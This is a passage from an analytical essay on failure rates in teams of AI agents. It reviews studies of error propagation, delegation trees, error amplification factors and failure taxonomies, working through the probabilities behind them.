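Bowen's argument for persistence therefore extends to misreadings only if someone notices them. With 84 handoffs and a 1% chance of refusal at each, retrying once after each refusal would raise the chance of success from 43% to 99%. If the 1% are misreadings and only half are noticed, even unlimited retries of those would raise it only to 66%.

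Combining approvals into packages carries over less well to delegated tasks. One signature can grant seven clearances, but whoever receives a single brief for seven jobs must still understand all seven, so merging briefs may not reduce the total risk.

If the root's four children read one another's interpretations and all adopt the same one, their misreadings cluster, which, as noted earlier, helps under a weakest-link rule. But if they interpret "holiday pay" separately, they may disagree, and their disagreement would show the root that its wording was unclear. Copying a reading may only make it look better supported than it is, while officials who join a bandwagon give the programme agreement it needs.

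The remedy of a smaller programme applies to the delegation tree almost unchanged. If the company handles holiday pay by hand for the first year, this removes a quarter of the tree's work and 21 of its 84 handoffs, and the chance of a clean program rises from 43% to 53%. The gain would be larger if holiday pay was the part the agents were most likely to misread, which seems probable.

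## What do measurements on teams of AI agents show?

Researchers can run a team of AI agents on many tasks, count how often it fails and keep every message, whereas nobody could rerun the Oakland programme. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports such runs for single agents and four kinds of team. Its latest version, revised in 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, team type and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

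The teams normally had three working agents. In a centralised team, an orchestrator gave them work and read their results for up to five rounds. This is a delegation tree of depth 1 with three leaves, so the measurements provide no direct evidence about deeper trees. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. In a decentralised team, they debated for three rounds. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the agents message one another.

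Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. A team therefore had to split its budget among several agents and the messages between them, whereas a single agent could use all of it on the task.

### Which tasks suit a team?

The average success rates differ enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
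|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench | Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

A question in Finance Agent is easy to split among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at the effect on its operations. PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was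 necessary.

Teams help less when a single agent already does well, and this result held up under more statistical checks than any other. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to help little or make results worse. One possible reason is that agents sometimes misread their briefs. Rong He estimates that one brief in 16 is misread, and multiplying the probabilities gives an 82% chance that all three briefs in a centralised team are read correctly. If one misread brief ruins the result, the team must succeed 21% more often than a single agent when all its briefs are read correctly, just to match that agent overall. This is impossible when the single agent succeeds more than 82% of the time, and hard even when its success rate is well below that.

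### What does "17.2 times" measure?

Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent at 1. The factor of 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents failed 54.5% of the time, averaged over the six benchmarks. Even a team that always failed would have only 1.8 times that error rate.

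The revised paper separates two measures. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralised ones. The much larger numbers are trace-level factors, which estimate from the text of each run how much extra work coordination failures cause.

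*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the large numbers with a theorem about failure rates. Suppose n agents do separate subtasks, each fails independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the result. The team then fails (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p times as often as one agent, a ratio of at most n. For three agents the limit is 3, so a factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates under this rule either.

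The trace-level factor is hard to interpret for independent teams. Their agents exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in such teams, yet these teams have the highest factor, 17.2. The factor also did not help predict success once the statistical model included the other measures. The table of success rates is therefore much better evidence about independent teams than the factor is.

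### Why separate agents did not average out their errors

Independent teams did worse than single agents on four of the six benchmarks, even though three independent attempts at a task should contain more information than one. The final step put the three outputs together without comparing them, averaging them or taking a vote, so a mistake in one agent's work went straight into the result.

Most of these tasks also have no answer that could be averaged. For example, there is no midpoint between two different plans for building a wall, as there is between two estimates of a company's revenue. Agents running on the same model probably shared some errors, and each had a smaller budget than the single agent.

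The choice of rule alone could have changed the score a lot. Suppose three agents each succeed 45.5% of the time, the single-agent average, and their failures are independent. A rule that requires all three to succeed would score 9%, one that requires at least two would score 43%, and one that requires at least one would score 84%. The independent teams actually averaged 38%. A majority vote would probably not have beaten a single agent by much, unless the wrong answers differed enough to split the vote.

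The same merging step seems to have worked differently on different tasks. In PlanCraft, if three independent agents each had the single agent's success rate, all three would be right 18% of the time. The independent teams scored 17%. The match may be a coincidence, since the agents on a team had smaller budgets than the single agent, but it fits a task where one wrong move spoils the plan. In Finance Agent, where a second agent's findings can fill a gap in the first one's, the independent teams scored 55% and the single agent 35%.

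Teams whose members checked one another (centralised, decentralised and hybrid) made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in Finance Agent, where structured numerical answers are relatively easy to check.

### Average marks and full marks

Graders also choose a rule for combining results. Workbench requires an agent's sequence of actions to match the expected one, so a single wrong action fails the whole task. Giving credit for each correct action would produce a much higher score for the same work.

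If a report meets each of k criteria with probability a, the average share of criteria met is a. The chance of meeting all of them is a^k if the failures are independent. With ten criteria and an average of 90%, independent failures leave 35% of reports with full marks. If all the failures fall in the same tenth of the reports, 90% of reports get full marks. For a given average and number of criteria, a smaller gap between the average score and the share of reports with full marks therefore shows that failures cluster more. In a delegated task, strong clustering might mean that one misread brief near the root spoiled several parts of the report.

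As in Kremer's model, a small rise in the average score can greatly increase the share of reports with full marks if failures are independent. But that share does not change if the extra points come from reports that still fail another criterion. A benchmark that gives only the average is therefore a poor guide for someone who needs a working payroll program.

### One bad input or a bad input for everyone?

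In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested roughly the difference between an inherited error and a leaf's own mistake. They put false information into questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In some runs every agent that read the shared input got the false version, and in others only one agent did.

One study tested how errors affect six kinds of team, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies, using three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it reached one agent. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent got the bad input.

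This supports the earlier argument that a mistake near the root does more damage than one further down. But the small loss from a single bad input may not carry over to the payroll tree. Agents that discuss or vote on the same question can correct one another, whereas each leaf of the payroll tree writes a different piece of code. The injected errors were also mostly wrong facts, and an agent may find a false date easier to reject than an instruction to do the wrong job.

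The size of the drop depended heavily on the shape of the team. The smallest drop among the examples was from 34% to 28%, in a team with a feedback loop. With the same model, a team whose agents were all connected fell from 38% to 8%.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict such effects from the behaviour of individual agents. Their method, REPA, compares pairs of runs that are identical except for an injected error. It measures how much the error changes what each agent reads and how much that change alters what the agent writes, then follows these effects through the team.

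Suppose a root combines reports from three children. Each child passes on 60% of a change in its input, and the root's answer changes by 30% of the change in any one report. An error in one child's input then changes the answer by 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of the error's size. The same error in all three inputs changes the answer by 54% of the error's size. If messages pass through more agents, the effect along each path is the product of the shares on that path, and the total effect is the sum over all paths.

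REPA does this with four scores for each message: factual errors, invented claims, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. Its prediction can be written as

y = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)Rz

Here z is the error in the input, and R gives the direct response of the agents that receive it. W carries changes from one agent to the next, so W² covers paths with two such steps and I covers paths with none. L is the number of steps on the longest path, and C selects the final answer.

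REPA's predictions put the test conditions in roughly the right order. Their rank correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a method that went straight from input to final answer. They were much less useful for predicting the size of an effect, with an average error between 0.22 and 0.24, against 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct method. REPA predicts how much the answer's content changes, not the chance that the team fails.

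REPA may be useful in practice for finding a faulty agent. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function, REPA identified that agent 77% of the time. Choosing by changes in each agent's own output succeeded only 43% of the time, because a working agent that receives bad input can look faulty too.

### Do later agents correct errors or spread them?

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that invented or unsupported claims became less common as text passed along a chain of agents, whereas the simplest models assumed that errors stay in the work. The team ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. In chains of three agents, the average "hallucination score" fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, a drop of about 36%.

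Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. An agent that removes doubtful claims may also remove or blur some true ones. The hallucination score averages over the claims in a response, so it can fall even if the response still contains an error that matters. For a product that follows a weakest-link rule, the fall in the score could overstate the improvement.

Every agent in these chains also saw the original question and all the earlier answers, which avoided a central problem of delegation trees. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much a reviewer helps when it has the original request than about how well agents work from briefs passed down a chain.

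*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error like the spread of a disease. At each step, an agent with the error may pass it to its neighbours at rate β, and it recovers at rate δ. The error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) measures how closely connected the team is. For a hub that exchanges messages with n other agents, ρ(A) is √n. With four agents around the hub, errors grow if β is more than half of δ, and with 64 they grow if it is more than an eighth. Wide fan-out therefore makes early spread easier in this model.

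The fitted model closely matched how errors spread in real teams. They spread quickly in teams with a central hub and more slowly in decentralised ones. Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator reduces factual errors. Both findings can hold, because an orchestrator can reject a bad report from one child and still send its own mistake to all of them. Whether the hub helps depends on where the error starts and whether the hub detects it.

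### How much depends on the first agent?

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested the planner, executor and critic chain mentioned at the start on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and general reasoning, using eight line-ups of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planner gave a first answer, the executor saw the question and that answer, and the critic saw both earlier answers. The "plan" was therefore an attempt at the whole question rather than a division of it into subtasks.

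The planner's error rate, the strongest predictor of failure, ranged from under 1% for Gemini on the programming questions to 40% for GPT-4o on the general reasoning questions. However, the rule for attributing errors may exaggerate the planner's role. If the first answer is wrong and no model corrects it, the error is attributed to the planner, even when the question is too hard for all three models.

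Barrak's accuracy figures also show that the value of later agents depends on which model goes first. Across 5,384 runs, 901 first answers and about 690 final answers were wrong, a net reduction of just under a quarter. With GPT-4o as planner on the general reasoning questions, later agents cut the number of wrong answers from 213 to 84. With Gemini as planner, the number started at 190 and barely changed. Weaker models are unlikely to correct a strong planner's errors, and a strong model may well repeat its own mistakes.

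Barrak concludes that structured handoffs, with a consistent format and a record of each stage, greatly improve accuracy. On the programming questions, a chain of three Claude agents scored 61% in the simple version and 98% in the structured one. But 96% of Claude's first answers in the structured version were already correct, compared with 54% when it answered alone. Most of the gain therefore came before the first handoff, perhaps from a clearer prompt or answer format.

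### Does the weakest agent set the limit?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, argue that the agent with the hardest subtask caps the whole team's performance. They compared teams with single agents on 15 datasets. In about 80% of cases, both were right or both were wrong. A single agent could do the easy tasks, and dividing the work usually didn't help when some part was too hard.

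A high share of ties fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Two systems that run on the same model would often agree even if no single subtask were the bottleneck. A cap is also hard to distinguish from multiplication when one agent is much weaker than the rest. If three agents succeed 60%, 95% and 95% of the time, the cap is 60% and the product is 54%. With 20 equally good agents, the two rules would give very different results, but few experiments use teams that large.

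Gao and colleagues also found failures outside the hardest subtask. In one programming team, the reviewer listed so many unusual cases that the programmer produced worse code. A mathematics team lost the right answer in a handoff, although every agent was able to solve the problem. One agent found the answer, 55, but the summary recorded only that the three solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same agent rejected 55 and gave 28.

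In Kim and colleagues' tests of mixed-model teams, the damage from a weak agent depended on the combining rule. A centralised team of GPT-5 models answered 34% of the web questions correctly. The score fell to 21% with the much weaker GPT-5-nano as orchestrator, and to 19% with GPT-5-nano as the subagents. But among teams that debated and voted, two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5-nano scored 56%, compared with 50% for three GPT-5 agents. The six-point gain may be chance, but there was no sign that the weak agent lowered the team's score.

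If one agent does limit the team, it is the natural one to give more resources. *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which agent will be weakest on a task and gives that agent the most extra attempts. The system averaged 82.2% accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

The probabilities partly support this approach. Suppose one agent in a chain is right 60% of the time and another 95%. Replacing the weaker agent with a vote among three independent copies raises its accuracy to 65%, a relative gain of 8%. The same change gives the stronger agent a relative gain of less than 5%. But voting can make an agent worse if it is right less than half the time, so the very weakest link may need a better model or a clearer brief instead. In Bian and colleagues' system, agents also see earlier attempts when they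 try again, so the errors are not independent.

### Do better models make teams unnecessary?

The advantage of teams over single agents has often shrunk as models improved. Gao and colleagues note that in an earlier study with ChatGPT, a team scored 68% on a set of short programming problems and a single agent scored 52%. When they repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team scored 81% and the single agent 80%. Teams also processed far more text, in one case 220 times as much input as a single agent.

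*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar result for office software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a planner and executor together completed 78.8% of tasks, and a single agent completed 78.7% at a lower cost. The planner helped weaker models modestly. It explored the task before acting, which sometimes revealed information that a single agent would have missed.

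Teams can still outperform single agents on harder tasks. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web questions. The single agents scored between 34% and 45%, and the best teams scored between 48% and 50%. Independent teams did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with the two Gemini models.

All of these models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Yu and colleagues tested teams of open models that had modest scores even on clean questions, and Barrak's teams included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The best current models would probably make fewer errors on the same tasks than these studies found. But current models also take on much longer jobs, so they may make many more handoffs, even if the error rate per handoff is lower.

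### How many failures start with a misread instruction?

Most of these experiments count wrong answers, whether or not a misreading caused them. Records of failed runs offer more detail. The best-known collection is MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures into 14 types.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares in MAST's three broad categories, from an analysis of more than 200 runs of seven systems:

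| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% |
| Task verification | 21.30% |

The dataset has since grown to more than 1,600 runs. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), the first category includes agents that break the rules of their task or role, or don't know when to stop. The second includes agents that drift off the task or ignore what others told them. The third covers missing or faulty checks. An agent that misreads "holiday pay" could belong in either of the first two categories, and one that fails to catch the mistake would belong in the third.

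*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a finer breakdown using MAST's types, with 7.4% for drifting off the task and 6.8% for failing to ask when something is unclear. These types come closer to interpretive errors, but neither is quite the same as a misreading, because an agent may understand its brief and still drift, or fail to ask and then guess correctly.

These percentages also can't be used directly as ε, because they are shares of failures rather than chances per handoff. Suppose half of a team's runs fail, each for one reason, and the two types together account for 14% of the failures. They then affect 7% of all runs. That is about one misread brief in 42 if each run has three handoffs, but about one in 1,200 if each has 84. The same percentages can therefore correspond to very different values of ε.

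The mix of failure types also varies greatly between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) classifies failures in three systems. Mistakes in dividing up the task account for 34% of failures in one and none in the other two. The 34% appears to be ten failures out of 29, so it is a rough figure.

Finding rare types of failure requires much larger samples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which covers 3,211 failed runs, lists misread evidence or tool output among the rarest types, along with poor sharing of information. A sample of 50 runs is enough to find all of its broad categories, but finding about 99% of the detailed ones takes 2,000. A small study could easily miss a type of misreading that would matter in a tree with thousands of handoffs.

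Failure labels may also depend on who assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same final responses and correct answers, and the models sometimes assigned different causes to the same team failure.

Kim and colleagues count misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the facts as coordination failures. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones. In centralised teams, forgotten context was more common than coordination failures, at 8.3%. If the 1.8% is a share of runs, and each run had at least three briefs, fewer than one brief in 160 was misread. That is far below Rong He's estimate of one in 16, although the two studies used different systems and labelled errors differently.

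A more direct measurement would adapt Yu and colleagues' paired runs. Researchers could change the meaning of one phrase in a parent's brief, keep everything else the same, and measure how much of the final product changes. To estimate ε itself, they could ask each child, before it starts work, to state how it interprets the parent's brief, then compare its answer with the parent's intended meaning.
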